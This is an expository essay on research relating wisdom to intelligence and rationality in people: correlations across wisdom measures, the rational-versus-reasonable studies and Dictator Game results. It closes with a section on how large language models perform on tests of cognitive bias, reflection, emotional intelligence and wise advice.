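In *Intelligence and wisdom*, Glück and Scherpf (2022) tested whether the relationship is triangular and whether it changes with age. In their first study, 318 participants in three age groups (15 to 20, 30 to 40 and 60 to 70) took the Berlin test and tests of fluid and crystallized intelligence.

Crystallized intelligence was a necessary condition for wisdom in all three age groups. Fluid intelligence, or reasoning ability, was necessary only in the two younger groups, and only up to a certain level. Beyond that level, further reasoning ability no longer seems to make a difference.

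That would help explain why the average correlation with fluid intelligence is so low. If extra ability makes a difference only near the bottom of the range, it will make none for most people in a typical sample. University students, for example, may nearly all be above the threshold.

In the second study, 155 people aged 23 to 90 took four measures of wisdom. Crystallized intelligence was again necessary but not sufficient for wisdom on the performance measures. There were also signs that fluid intelligence may become necessary in advanced old age. This makes sense if very old people have plenty of knowledge about life, but some can no longer keep enough of it in mind to use it on a complicated problem.

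Self-reported wisdom, by contrast, had no relationship to fluid intelligence and a moderate one to crystallized intelligence. The relationship with crystallized intelligence was linear, with no sign of a triangular pattern.

The evidence that people need a fair amount of knowledge to be wise comes from tests they take by talking or writing, which may underrate wise people who say little. A woman who left school at 11 might now settle most of the quarrels in her village because she knows whom to speak to first and when to say nothing. If a stranger giving her the Berlin test asked about an imaginary girl who wants to get married, she might say only a sentence or two and get a low score. If there are many people like her, a good vocabulary could be necessary for a high score on the test without being necessary for wisdom. Glück and Scherpf's results are compatible with this, but also with wisdom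 itself requiring a fair amount of knowledge.

Another study, *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults* (2022), measured wisdom with a questionnaire, so people couldn't score higher by giving longer answers. The participants were 141 healthy people in San Francisco with an average age of 76. Their self-reported wisdom had almost no correlation with processing speed (.02). It had a small correlation with executive functioning (.18), which includes abilities such as planning and switching between tasks, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, sex and education. Wisdom also wasn't related to memory for events or to the size of two regions at the front of the brain.

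The researchers conclude that fluid intelligence leaves more than 95% of the variation in wisdom unexplained. The arithmetic is correct, since a correlation of .18 explains about 3% of the variation, but the figure may exaggerate how separate the two traits are. The unexplained part includes the measurement error in both tests, and even a correlation of .50 would leave 75% unexplained. The true correlation between wisdom and executive functioning could plausibly be as high as .34. Controlling for education may also have removed some of the real relationship, because people who reason well tend to stay in school longer and may learn something about life there.

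These results fit the low correlations that Dong and colleagues found for questionnaires. They are weaker evidence about whether a person needs to reason well to give wise advice, because participants in the study did not have to give advice.

### Does wisdom affect how people use their intelligence?

Two traits can be nearly uncorrelated and still jointly affect behavior. Many psychologists consider intelligence morally neutral because people can use it to help others or to cheat them, and they think wisdom determines which they do. If so, greater intelligence should go with more helpful behavior among wise people but not among unwise ones.

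Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026), in *Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?*, tested this and the same idea about creativity in two studies. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass*. In the first study, 132 people wrote about how they would handle difficult situations, such as a student's argument with their parents over travel plans. The researchers used these responses to divide them into groups that showed more or less wise thinking. The participants also said how they would deal with everyday problems, which measured their social intelligence, and described a time when they had to think creatively. Finally, they imagined being in a submarine with limited oxygen and said how willing they would be to share it with a stranger.

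More creative people were less willing to share, but only among those who scored low in wise thinking. In the second study, which used questionnaires from 801 people, creativity was linked to being considerate in everyday life only among those with high wisdom scores.

Intelligence didn't show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent evidence in either study that wisdom changed the relationship between intelligence and helpfulness. They suggest that creativity is more open-ended than intelligence, and so easier to turn toward good or bad ends.

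This result would surprise anyone who thinks that wisdom directs intelligence, but it is easy to overinterpret. Zhang and colleagues measured social intelligence, meaning skill in dealing with people, so their results may not apply to the abilities measured by IQ tests. The first study was also small. If the two groups had 66 people each, their correlations between intelligence and sharing would have had to differ by about .35 to be statistically significant. Wise people could also be more helpful than unwise people at every level of intelligence, which would matter a great deal in practice but wouldn't mean that wisdom changes how intelligence affects helpfulness.

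Another problem with the second study is that its wisdom questionnaire included virtues such as fairness and benevolence, and the outcome was people's own ratings of how considerate they were. People who like to describe themselves as kind would tend to score high on both.

### Do the wisdom tests agree with one another?

If intelligence and wisdom are distinct, we should expect low correlations between them. But a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation with intelligence. Psychologists therefore need evidence that wisdom tests measure wisdom, and the obvious check is whether people who do well on one wisdom test also do well on others.

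Measures of wisdom mostly correlate with one another, but only weakly. Dong and colleagues report correlations usually between .20 and .40, much lower than researchers would expect from tests of the same thing. When Dong and Fournier combined the self-report measures into one component and the performance measures into another, the two components correlated at just .11. Glück, König and colleagues (2013) compared four well-known measures in *How to measure wisdom* and warned that the choice of measure can strongly influence the results.

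On the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people describe how they handled a recent conflict. The scale shows that a test can look reliable and still be a poor measure of a lasting trait. According to *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, people answer its 21 questions very consistently, with a reliability above .90. But when the scale's developers gave it to the same people two years apart, their scores correlated at only .48. People may have changed in that time, or described a different kind of quarrel. The scale's correlations with other wisdom measures ranged from .19 to .39.

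We can work out roughly how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that two wisdom tests correlate at .30 only because both reflect a single trait, and that both reflect it equally well. Each test must then correlate with the trait itself at √.30, or about .55. If wisdom and intelligence were one and the same trait, each wisdom test would correlate at about .50 with an intelligence test that had a reliability of .85:

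√.30 × √.85 ≈ .50

None of the wisdom tests comes close to this. The Berlin test correlates at .22 with intelligence, and the average for all the tests is .12. So even quite poor tests are good enough to show that wisdom, as psychologists measure it, isn't the same thing as intelligence.

The wisdom tests aren't good enough to show how closely intelligence and wisdom are related. On the same assumptions, the correlation between intelligence and the trait behind the Berlin test would be .22 ÷ .50, or about .44. If the wisdom tests correlated with each other at only .20, the estimate would rise to about .53, almost the same as Burgoyne and colleagues' figure for intelligence and rationality. These estimates are too high if intelligence also raises Berlin scores in ways unrelated to wisdom, such as by making people more articulate. But anyone who quotes .22 as the correlation between intelligence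 and wisdom is assuming that the Berlin test measures wisdom almost perfectly.

The same reasoning gives contradictory results when applied to self-report and performance measures together. They correlate at .11, so if they measured one trait equally well, each would correlate with it at about .33. The trait's estimated correlation with intelligence would then be about .49 based on the performance measures and .10 based on the self-report measures. These estimates can't both be right, so either one kind of measure is much worse than the other, or they measure different things.

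### Two traits called wisdom?

The other correlations in the meta-analysis suggest that they do measure different things, at least in part.

| Trait | Self-report wisdom | Performance wisdom |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 | .18 |
| Agreeableness | .28 | .04 |
| Extraversion | .26 | .03 |
| Conscientiousness | .20 | −.01 |
| Neuroticism | −.30 | −.05 |
| Self-esteem | .33 | .03 |
| Intelligence | .03 | .15 |

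People who describe themselves as wise tend to be sociable, calm and pleased with themselves, but hardly more intelligent than average. People who give answers that raters consider wise are a little more intelligent than average and more open to new ideas, but their personalities are otherwise much like other people's.

Dong and colleagues don't think this is a reason to doubt that wisdom exists. They compare wisdom to creativity, which psychologists divide into everyday creativity and the kind that other people recognize as an achievement. In their view, questionnaires assess how wise people feel in daily life, while performance measures assess whether others would consider them wise. They also point out that both kinds of wisdom correlate with openness and a sense of personal growth, which may be what all the theories have in common.

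The fact that both kinds of measure correlate with openness is weak evidence of a common core, because two different traits can easily have a correlate in common. Tall people, for example, tend to be both heavier and better at basketball, but weight and basketball skill aren't forms of the same trait. If openness were the only thing connecting self-report and performance wisdom, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with openness, .34 × .18, or about .06. The actual correlation is .11, which isn't much higher.

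Another possible explanation for the self-report results is that some people rate themselves highly on everything. Scores on Ardelt's questionnaire correlate at .27 with measures of social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light. If wise people know their own faults, they should show this tendency less than others. Dong and colleagues checked whether the questionnaires most affected by it also had the strongest correlations with personality, and found no sign that they did. But they could compare only four questionnaires and advise caution about the result.

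Wise people are also supposed to be humble and concerned about others, so narcissists should score lower on wisdom, but neither kind of measure showed this. The average correlation between narcissism and wisdom was .04, although it came from only four samples and could plausibly be anywhere from −.13 to .22.

Glück and Weststrate think the measures disagree because each covers only some of the parts of wisdom. Of the six components in their own model, they count four in Ardelt's theory and two in the Berlin theory. They expect measures to correlate more strongly the more components they share. If they are right, each test could be fairly accurate for the parts it covers, but none would measure wisdom as a whole. The correlation between intelligence and "wisdom" would then depend on which part a researcher measured, and the table of seven tests seems to fit that pattern.

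### Is there a general wisdom factor?

Psychologists came to believe in general intelligence (*g*) because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. In the 2026 symposium by Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari, Sternberg argues that, as far as anyone knows, "there is no general wisdom (w) that is analogous to *g*".

Staudinger's term "general wisdom" can be confusing here, because it means only wisdom about life and other people's problems. A person could have a lot of it even if wisdom had no general factor like *g*.

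Sternberg's main reason is that wisdom depends heavily on knowledge, including the unspoken kind that people pick up from experience. A nurse with thirty years of experience may give excellent advice about a dying parent but terrible advice about a business partner. Sternberg adds that people can be wise at home but foolish at work, or wise only when they are relaxed.

The evidence doesn't clearly rule out a general factor of wisdom. Wisdom measures correlate with each other at .20 to .40, about as strongly as mental tests do, for which Stankov cites an average of .29. Psychologists consider the correlations between mental tests good evidence for *g*. Dong and colleagues also report that people who give wise answers to one dilemma on a performance test tend to give wise answers to the others.

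But the comparison with mental tests unfairly favors wisdom. The .29 is an average for narrow tests, such as vocabulary and completing patterns, which aren't meant to measure the whole of intelligence. Each wisdom measure is supposed to cover all or much of wisdom, so a fairer comparison would be with two complete IQ tests, which normally correlate far more strongly than .40. The dilemmas in a performance test are also alike in that people respond to each by talking or writing about a situation in which they have nothing at stake.

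Glück and colleagues did find a common factor, though only among questionnaires. They analyzed all the questions from three self-report scales together and picked the 21 most closely related to that factor. These questions make up the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale, which they say doesn't represent any particular theory of wisdom. According to the meta-analysis, its scores correlate at .41 with self-esteem and −.45 with neuroticism, at least as strongly as scores on any of the three original scales. The common factor may therefore partly reflect how good people feel about themselves.

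Sternberg's statement is a fair summary if it means that nobody has yet found a general wisdom factor. Researchers haven't shown that there isn't one, because they haven't looked for it the way they looked for *g*. To do that, they would need to give the same large group of people many performance tests of wisdom, covering family, work, money and politics, and check whether the same people did well on all of them. Sternberg and a colleague have recently proposed something similar to a general factor, "transcendent wisdom", which people show across many tasks and situations because they apply the same moral principles in all of them.

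If there is no general factor of wisdom, the average correlation between intelligence and wisdom depends on which measures of wisdom are included. Height, for example, helps a lot in basketball and hardly at all in darts, so its average correlation with sporting ability would depend mainly on which sports were counted. The .12 in the meta-analysis likewise partly reflects how many researchers chose the Berlin test and how many chose a questionnaire.

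Sternberg and Glück both doubt that any of these tests measures what matters most. Sternberg has seen too many leaders who said wise things at university and then used power mainly for their own benefit. Glück thinks the ideal test would be to observe how people behave in the situations that most call for wisdom, and she hopes AI will soon make it possible to create realistic versions of these situations. Intelligence might predict that behavior better than it predicts Berlin scores, since real problems are often more complicated than invented ones. It might also predict it worse, because intelligence can help people justify not listening during a quarrel.

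## Is a rational person thereby wise?

Stanovich and Sternberg both tried to explain why intelligent people do foolish things. Stanovich thought such people lacked rationality, and Sternberg thought they lacked wisdom. If both meant the same quality, a test of rational thinking would also be a test of wisdom. Psychologists have compared rationality and wisdom with intelligence many times, but hardly ever with each other.

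Rationality in the thin sense, which takes a person's goals as given, clearly isn't enough for wisdom. Wisdom is more plausibly rationality in the broad sense, which includes judging one's own goals. Suppose Clara is suing her brother over a strip of land between their houses. She has hired a good lawyer, judged her chances accurately and ignored the money she has already spent. But she has never asked whether the land matters more to her than her relationship with her brother. Broad rationality requires her to ask, and if she then drops the case, most of us would call that wise. *Why Wisdom?* (Halpern, 2001) similarly describes wisdom as critical thinking within a system of values.

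Other psychologists think wisdom also requires concern for others and sensitivity to context, which consistency alone can't provide. Clara might ask herself the question and decide, with no more inner conflict than the would-be dictator, that she would rather have the land. We could then call her unwise only by appealing to something outside her preferences, such as her brother's interests.

She may also have missed something. According to *Intelligence and Moral Development*, practical wisdom requires people not only to grasp moral rules but also to notice what matters ethically in a situation, think of several ways to respond, and carry out the best one. Clara could sincerely believe in treating her brother fairly and still not notice that he needs the strip for a wheelchair ramp.

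Stanovich doubts that "concern for others" is definite enough to be useful. He asks whether a wise person would divide their concern equally between themselves and others, whether all of the second half could go to their family, and whether that would be better or worse than 80% for oneself, 10% for one's country and 10% for the world. He accepts that most people think too much about the short term, and perhaps too much about themselves, but he knows of no theory of wisdom that gives the right balance. This is a good objection to the idea that wisdom would settle political disputes, but a weaker one to the concept of wisdom, since we can recognize a miser even though nobody can say exactly how much a generous person gives.

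### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Clara's friends might say she is being rational but not reasonable. Economists traditionally define a rational person as someone who consistently maximizes their own preferences. Courts often ask instead what a reasonable person would have done, given the circumstances and what people can fairly expect of one another. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, studied whether ordinary people make the same distinction.

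In the first study, 239 people listed words describing someone who behaves rationally and someone who behaves reasonably. They described both as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but were more likely to call the rational person logical and unemotional, and the reasonable person honest, kind and fair. In a second study, people expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to accept one that was good enough.

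The researchers also studied how writers use the two words. Coders judged whether the nouns that most often appear with each word concerned the individual ("self", "person") or depended on context, such as other people or an uncertain future ("discretion", "precaution"). A noun could count as both or neither. For Russian, the coders judged a random sample of sentences.

| Texts | With "rational": individual | With "rational": context | With "reasonable": individual | With "reasonable": context |
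|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language news | 33% | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| American soap operas | 36% | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% | 43% | 38% | 72% |
| Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts | 45–70% | 5–14% | 15–18% | 43–56% |

Some of this pattern probably comes from legal phrases that journalists repeat. The soap operas are a useful check because their language is less formal. The difference in context words also appeared there, but the difference in individual words was not statistically significant.

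### Dividing ten dollars

In the Dictator Game, one player has $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who must accept it. A player who cares only about money should give nothing. Across three experiments, participants expected a reasonable person to give about $0.70 to $2 more than a rational person. The average amount participants said they would give fell between the two.

Grossmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 600 people in Pakistan: bankers, street merchants and rural people who mostly barter. The difference was clear among the merchants and barterers, but not statistically significant among the bankers. People with more education were less likely to expect extra generosity from a reasonable person, so the distinction doesn't seem to depend on a Western or advanced education.

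*The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025) includes a follow-up in which 697 people in China divided 100 units of currency. On average, they expected a reasonable person to give 46 and a rational person 29, and said they would give 35 themselves. The Chinese phrase used for "reasonable" literally refers to understanding people's feelings as well as reason, which may have widened the gap. Even so, participants didn't expect a rational person to be completely selfish.

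Whether people think about rationality or reasonableness also slightly affects their choices. In one of the 2020 experiments, 1,116 people recalled a time when someone had acted either rationally or reasonably, then said how they would divide $10. Those who recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, compared with $3.96 for those who recalled a rational one.

People distinguish being reasonable from being rational and from being kind, as their judgments of the Prisoner's Dilemma show. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Of 387 participants, 78% expected a reasonable person to cooperate, while only 49% expected a rational person to. But if one player had cooperated in a round and the other hadn't, participants thought it reasonable, though not kind, for the first player to stop cooperating.

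People also seem to know which standard serves their interests. In negotiations, lawsuits and similar conflicts, they tended to want a rational person to represent them and a reasonable person to represent the other side.

### When fairness is one of the goals

The conflict between the rational choice and the reasonable choice depends on what the player wants. Suppose Dana is dividing the $10 and dislikes having more than the other player. As long as she has at least as much as they do, we can write the value of an outcome to her as:

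own money − 0.6 × (own money − other player's money)

If she keeps everything, she has $10 more than the other player, so the value is 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.

| Amount Dana gives | Value if she cares only about her own money | Value if she also dislikes having more |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 4 |
| $4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| $5 | 5 | 5 |

Each dollar she gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth $1.20 to her, so she does best by giving half. If she also dislikes having less than the other player, she has no reason to give more. An economist would call this choice rational, and most people would call it reasonable. Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that economists can in this way build fairness into a person's preferences.

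The distinction doesn't disappear completely, though. If we change 0.6 to 0.4, Dana should keep all the money, because that is worth 6 to her and an equal split is worth only 5. Her preferences are equally consistent in both cases. Someone who thinks she ought to care more about the other player needs a reason other than consistency. Reflecting on her goals might or might not lead her to care more.

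What is fair also depends on context. If the other player had earned the $10, or Dana had promised them $8, an equal split would no longer be fair. She could add the promise to her formula, but only if she remembered it and saw that it mattered. If she overlooked it, even a perfect calculation would give her the wrong split.

People who think wisdom is broad rationality could reply that judging goals well includes noticing such things and giving other people's interests proper weight. If so, the two views hardly differ in what they expect of a wise person. But "rationality" then means much more than any current test of rational thinking measures.

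### Is the reasonable person the wise one?

In the 2025 data, 465 North Americans rated a rational person and a reasonable person on 28 traits. They rated the reasonable person as kinder and more empathetic, but there was no significant difference in how wise they thought the two were. This is a reason not to treat "reasonable" as another word for "wise", even though laypeople's idea of wisdom includes fairness and concern for others.

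Chinese participants associated wisdom more with the rational person than with the reasonable one. Two words that the researchers translated as "wise" and "wisdom" made up over 6% of their descriptions of the rational person, and neither was among the most common descriptions of the reasonable person. One of these words can also mean cleverness, so this evidence isn't very strong. But it fits the twelve-country survey, in which seeming reflective counted for more than seeming caring.

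People may want rationality for some problems and reasonableness for others. In another of the 2025 experiments, 464 participants compared a rational candidate and a reasonable candidate for several jobs. About 59% trusted the reasonable candidate more when the job was messy, with uncertainty and competing interests, compared with about 44% when it had a clear aim and called for logic. Wisdom researchers mostly study messy problems, which may be why their theories emphasize balance and context so much.

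### How much do the test scores overlap?

There don't seem to be any published correlations between a broad test of rational thinking, such as the CART, and a performance measure of wisdom, such as the Berlin test or Grossmann's wise reasoning task. We can't work out the missing correlation from those with intelligence (.695 for the CART and .22 for the Berlin test) either. If intelligence were the only connection between the two tests, they should correlate at about .695 × .22, or .15. But the possible range is much wider:

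.15 ± √((1 − .695²) × (1 − .22²)) ≈ −.55 to .85

So, as far as the arithmetic goes, rational people could be much wiser than average or somewhat less wise.

Intellectual humility is the best candidate for a trait that rationality and wisdom share, because wisdom experts rate it highly and researchers who study reasoning also count it as part of their subject. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) treats it as one of four aspects of analytic thinking, along with actively open-minded thinking, cognitive reflection and need for cognition (roughly, the enjoyment of thinking).

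The questionnaires overlap as well. One of the humility questions in that study is whether people sometimes find a good argument against a firmly held belief. Stanovich and Toplak say their questionnaire on open-minded thinking measures, among other things, willingness to switch perspectives. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale has questions about much the same habit. Scores on these questionnaires would probably correlate, but partly because the questions are so similar. Open-minded people are also no less prone to myside bias than other people, so we can't assume they would be humble in a quarrel with their own family.

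Rationality researchers and wisdom researchers may also disagree about how much humility is desirable. A rational person should be exactly as confident as their record justifies. Someone who is right 90% of the time but feels only 60% sure is making a mistake, though a rater scoring wise reasoning might credit their doubts.

Some habits may even help on one kind of test and hurt on the other. The Linda problem requires people to set aside a vivid description, while Berlin raters give credit for attention to the details of a person's life. Someone who always ignored such details would do well on the Linda problem and badly on a Berlin dilemma. A person who could tell which approach a problem needed would do well on both.

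Some evidence suggests that good reasoning and attention to feelings go together. *Higher emotional awareness is associated with greater domain-general reflective tendencies* (2022) measured reflection with a seven-question cognitive reflection test, the open-minded thinking questionnaire and two CART subtests. People who were more aware of emotions tended to be more reflective, which doesn't fit the common image of the rational person as unemotional. But emotional awareness is only a small part of wisdom, and a person could be very aware of emotions and use that to commit fraud.

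### The missing study

To find out how closely rationality and wisdom are related, researchers would have to test the same adults for both. Participants could take the short form of the CART and then discuss several Berlin dilemmas and conflicts of the kind Grossmann uses. Raters who didn't know the CART scores could then score these discussions for wisdom.

The participants would also need to take a good set of intelligence tests, because intelligence alone could produce a correlation of about .15. If the true correlation were .30, a sample of about 180 people would give researchers an 80% chance of showing that intelligence wasn't the whole explanation. They would need more people to allow for error in the intelligence tests.

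It would help to add a math-free test of whether people stop and think. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* that questions without math can measure this. If scores on such a test correlated with wisdom scores, the correlation couldn't simply reflect skill with numbers.

Finally, researchers should measure concern for others separately, preferably by giving participants real money to divide as well as asking about their values. They could then examine the participants who score high on rationality but low on wisdom. If most of these participants had overlooked important facts about the people in the dilemmas, prompting them to consider those people's circumstances might be enough to improve their answers. If they gave excellent advice but kept all the money, the gap between their rationality and their wisdom would be due to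 what they care about, and only a definition of wisdom that includes good aims would count them as unwise.

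## What happens when AI systems take tests of rationality and wisdom?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer most of the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Researchers have often tested their rational thinking, but have tested their wisdom much less. It is hard to find a study that gives the same models full tests of intelligence, rationality and wisdom, so the evidence comes from separate studies, many of which tested models that companies have since replaced.

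### Reflection and bias problems

If the lily pads on a lake double in area every day and cover the whole lake in 10 days, they cover half of it on day 9, though many people think of day 5. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave language models problems that invite this kind of mistake in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022; final version 2023). GPT-3 made errors much like people's intuitive ones, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them. According to PsyPost, the researchers also gave the tasks to 500 people. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that fewer than 40% of people got such problems right.

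Another early study, which The Decoder describes, used tasks designed to reveal human biases. GPT-4 was right more often than the other models, but its mistakes were more like human ones.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. They answered 30 questions about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each question had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the models chose an answer on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is:

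(average answer to the biasing version − average answer to the neutral version) ÷ (number of options − 1)

Kraishan scores a shift as positive when it goes in the direction typical of people. If an irrelevant number moves a model's average answer from 4 to 5.6 on the 11-option scale, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = .16.

| Bias | The human error | Average score | Reliable across the five questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
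| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate | .163 | Yes |
| Framing | Changing one's choice when only the wording changes | −.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Minding a loss more than an equal gain | −.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | Favoring evidence for what one already believes | −.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | Sticking with a failing decision because one made it | −.070 | No |
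| Availability | Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | −.035 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias the models showed in the same way people do. The wording of a question also affected their choices, but in the opposite direction from people's, so a researcher who checked only for the human error would have missed this framing effect.

The negative scores aren't all evidence of irrationality, though. Kraishan treats any shift as a bias, on the grounds that the two versions of a question contain the same relevant information. But Kraishan also suggests that someone maximizing expected value would produce the loss-aversion result. If so, the two versions differ in a way that should affect the choice, and the largest score in the table may partly reflect good reasoning.

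Some of these models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. Thinking didn't reduce bias, though it should have if it works like deliberate thought in people. In GPT-5.1, the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was .299 with thinking and .243 without. Across all four model families, the thinking versions were more biased by .031, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and bias didn't reliably fall as the amount of thinking grew.

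Much longer thinking might still help. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, whatever limit Kraishan set, and even the model that thought longest averaged at most about 3,400 on any question. But the result is a bit like Baron's imagined memory pill, because extra capacity helps little if nothing prompts the model to use it on the source of the error. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it, though only by about a tenth on average.

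### Letters to an advice column

Tests of wisdom have been much less thorough. In *Dear AI*, Robson describes an informal one from 2024, in which Grossmann asked GPT-4 and Claude Opus about problems based on letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Three research assistants scored the answers on five features of wise reasoning, giving up to three points for each.

One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest conversation, a compromise and perhaps counseling. Its advice scored 2 each for recognizing that things might change, seeking a compromise and expecting the conflict to be resolved, but 0 for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. Both models tended to show this pattern. Grossmann's impression was that the models could seem better than people on several features, but not on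 humility. However, no group of people answered exactly the same prompts, and Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty".

Robson also reports that in 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT parts of the Wechsler IQ test and it scored 155, higher than 99.9% of people. It wouldn't be very surprising if a person with that IQ got 6 out of 15 for wise reasoning, because wise reasoning hardly correlates with intelligence in people. But different versions of ChatGPT may have taken the two tests, and a single pair of scores can't show how closely two abilities are related.

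Studies that compare models with people on the Berlin wisdom test are harder to find. A Treehole.hk article describes someone asking ChatGPT to imagine being a 15-year-old girl and give its thoughts on marriage. The answer covered the girl's ambitions and the legal and family sides of marriage, all of which Berlin raters might reward, but the article includes no scores.

Models have done well on tests of related abilities. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro found that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. In another study, which PsyPost describes, five chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot training chose the best and worst of four responses to each of 12 social situations.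 The chatbots' choices matched those of 109 experts more closely than the applicants' choices did. But choosing from a list is easier than answering a Berlin dilemma, because the test-taker doesn't have to think of the good response.

Some dilemmas have no clearly good response, and a wise person should notice this. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and 3,795 descriptions of people with different values who might face them. Models had to judge each decision from such a person's point of view. When the person would be torn, GPT-5 was right only 24% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. Reasoning habits that help models with math didn't help them with these dilemmas.

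More recent models may give better advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports how often 18 models gave advice that addressed a person's feelings but neglected their goal. Two independent raters scored 96 answers to scenarios designed to provoke this mistake. The most advanced models made it in 8% of cases, compared with 33% to 40% for the other three groups of models. The 8% represents only a handful of answers, but the gap was even larger in the researchers' own ratings, which they made without knowing which model wrote each answer. The study compared models only with each other, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistake.

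### Was metacognition missing?

In the 2024 version of their paper on wise machines, Johnson and colleagues argued that AI systems fail in so many different ways because they lack the metacognitive side of wisdom. Metacognition helps people choose when rules of thumb conflict, such as "trust your own judgment" and "trust the expert." AI researchers had worked much more on the rules of thumb than on how to choose between them.

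Some of their examples have held up better than others. In one, models falsely claimed to have access to up-to-date information or to be able to act in the physical world. Many AI systems can now search the web, so the first claim is often true. The version Johnson and colleagues published in 2026 drops this example and says models do have rudimentary metacognition. Models can, for instance, sort math problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction.

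The 2026 version keeps three other complaints: models misjudge their own goals and abilities, misjudge the strength of their evidence, and often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. In 2024, the evidence for these complaints came largely from studies of that year's models or earlier ones, so it is unclear how well they describe the best models of late 2026.

Johnson and colleagues have also narrowed their claim, and now say the weak point is "perspectival" metacognition, the ability to coordinate viewpoints that conflict and may not share a common measure of value. The low scores for perspective-taking in Grossmann's test and for torn decisions in *CLASH* fit this claim. But most existing tests of machine metacognition measure something simpler, namely whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

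### Do machine abilities rise together?

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models' test scores as psychologists did in people's, treating each model as one test-taker.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger general factor in models than in people. It accounted for about 94% of the variation in models' total scores, compared with between 80% and 90% for people. Later studies also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, math, programming and science.

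If every pair of those five tests correlated equally, 90% would imply a correlation of:

(5 × .90 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ .88

The average between people's mental tests is .29.

The figure for machines is probably inflated. Ilić and Gignac point out that models don't get tired or distracted, which makes their scores very reliable, and that the tests in their study were quite similar to one another. Models also differ from each other much more than adults do, and newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. This can make abilities correlate even if they have no other connection, just as vocabulary would correlate strongly with height in a group of children aged 3 to 18, because older children have more of both. If two abilities each correlated at .90 with a model's size and had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at .90 × .90 = .81.

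The tests in these studies also don't measure wisdom, and they barely cover the biases that rationality researchers study, so they can't show whether a model that is better at math and programming is usually wiser too. If researchers did find such a correlation, it might be partly because the companies with the most capable models also put the most work into training them to give good advice.

### Questions the models have seen before

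The bat-and-ball problem has been in print since 2005, along with many explanations of the answer, so a model trained on much of the internet may give the right answer without working it out. One way to check is to change the problem so that the intuitive answer is correct. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar, rather than a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has matched the question to the familiar version instead of solving the one it was given.

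Rewording moral questions can reveal similar problems. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5's ratings of some published moral scenarios correlated at .97 with people's. When the researchers reworded the scenarios, people's ratings of the old and new versions correlated at only .54. GPT-3.5's correlated at .89, so it mostly repeated its earlier ratings. Newer models might do better, but the near-perfect match on the original scenarios wasn't good evidence that GPT-3.5 judged as people do.

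*Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked models to write new cognitive reflection problems unlike the published ones and found systematic failures. Writing a good problem of this kind requires knowing why people get it wrong, so remembering the answers to published problems doesn't help much.

Questionnaires are even easier to recognize. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost perfectly matched the questions on a widely used values questionnaire to the values they measure, and converted answers to scores without mistakes. Researchers have also published many wisdom questionnaires, and a model that has learned how they are scored could produce almost any score.

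A model's answers are hard to interpret even if it has never seen the questionnaire. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set of tests that includes the Need for Cognition scale, on which people report how much they enjoy thinking. People's answers reflect years of choosing or avoiding difficult problems. Without evidence that a model has similar habits, we can learn little from its answers about how it reasons.

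### Sounding wise

A model might also do well on a completely new dilemma because it has learned what wise answers sound like. It could mention both sides, admit uncertainty and suggest a compromise whether or not the situation called for it.

The Decoder describes a study that compared ChatGPT's responses to 18 couples-therapy cases with responses from 13 experienced therapists. People could barely tell which were which, and they rated ChatGPT's higher for empathy and cultural competence. But ChatGPT's responses were also longer and more positive, which may explain some of the difference. Length and tone could affect ratings on the Berlin test too.

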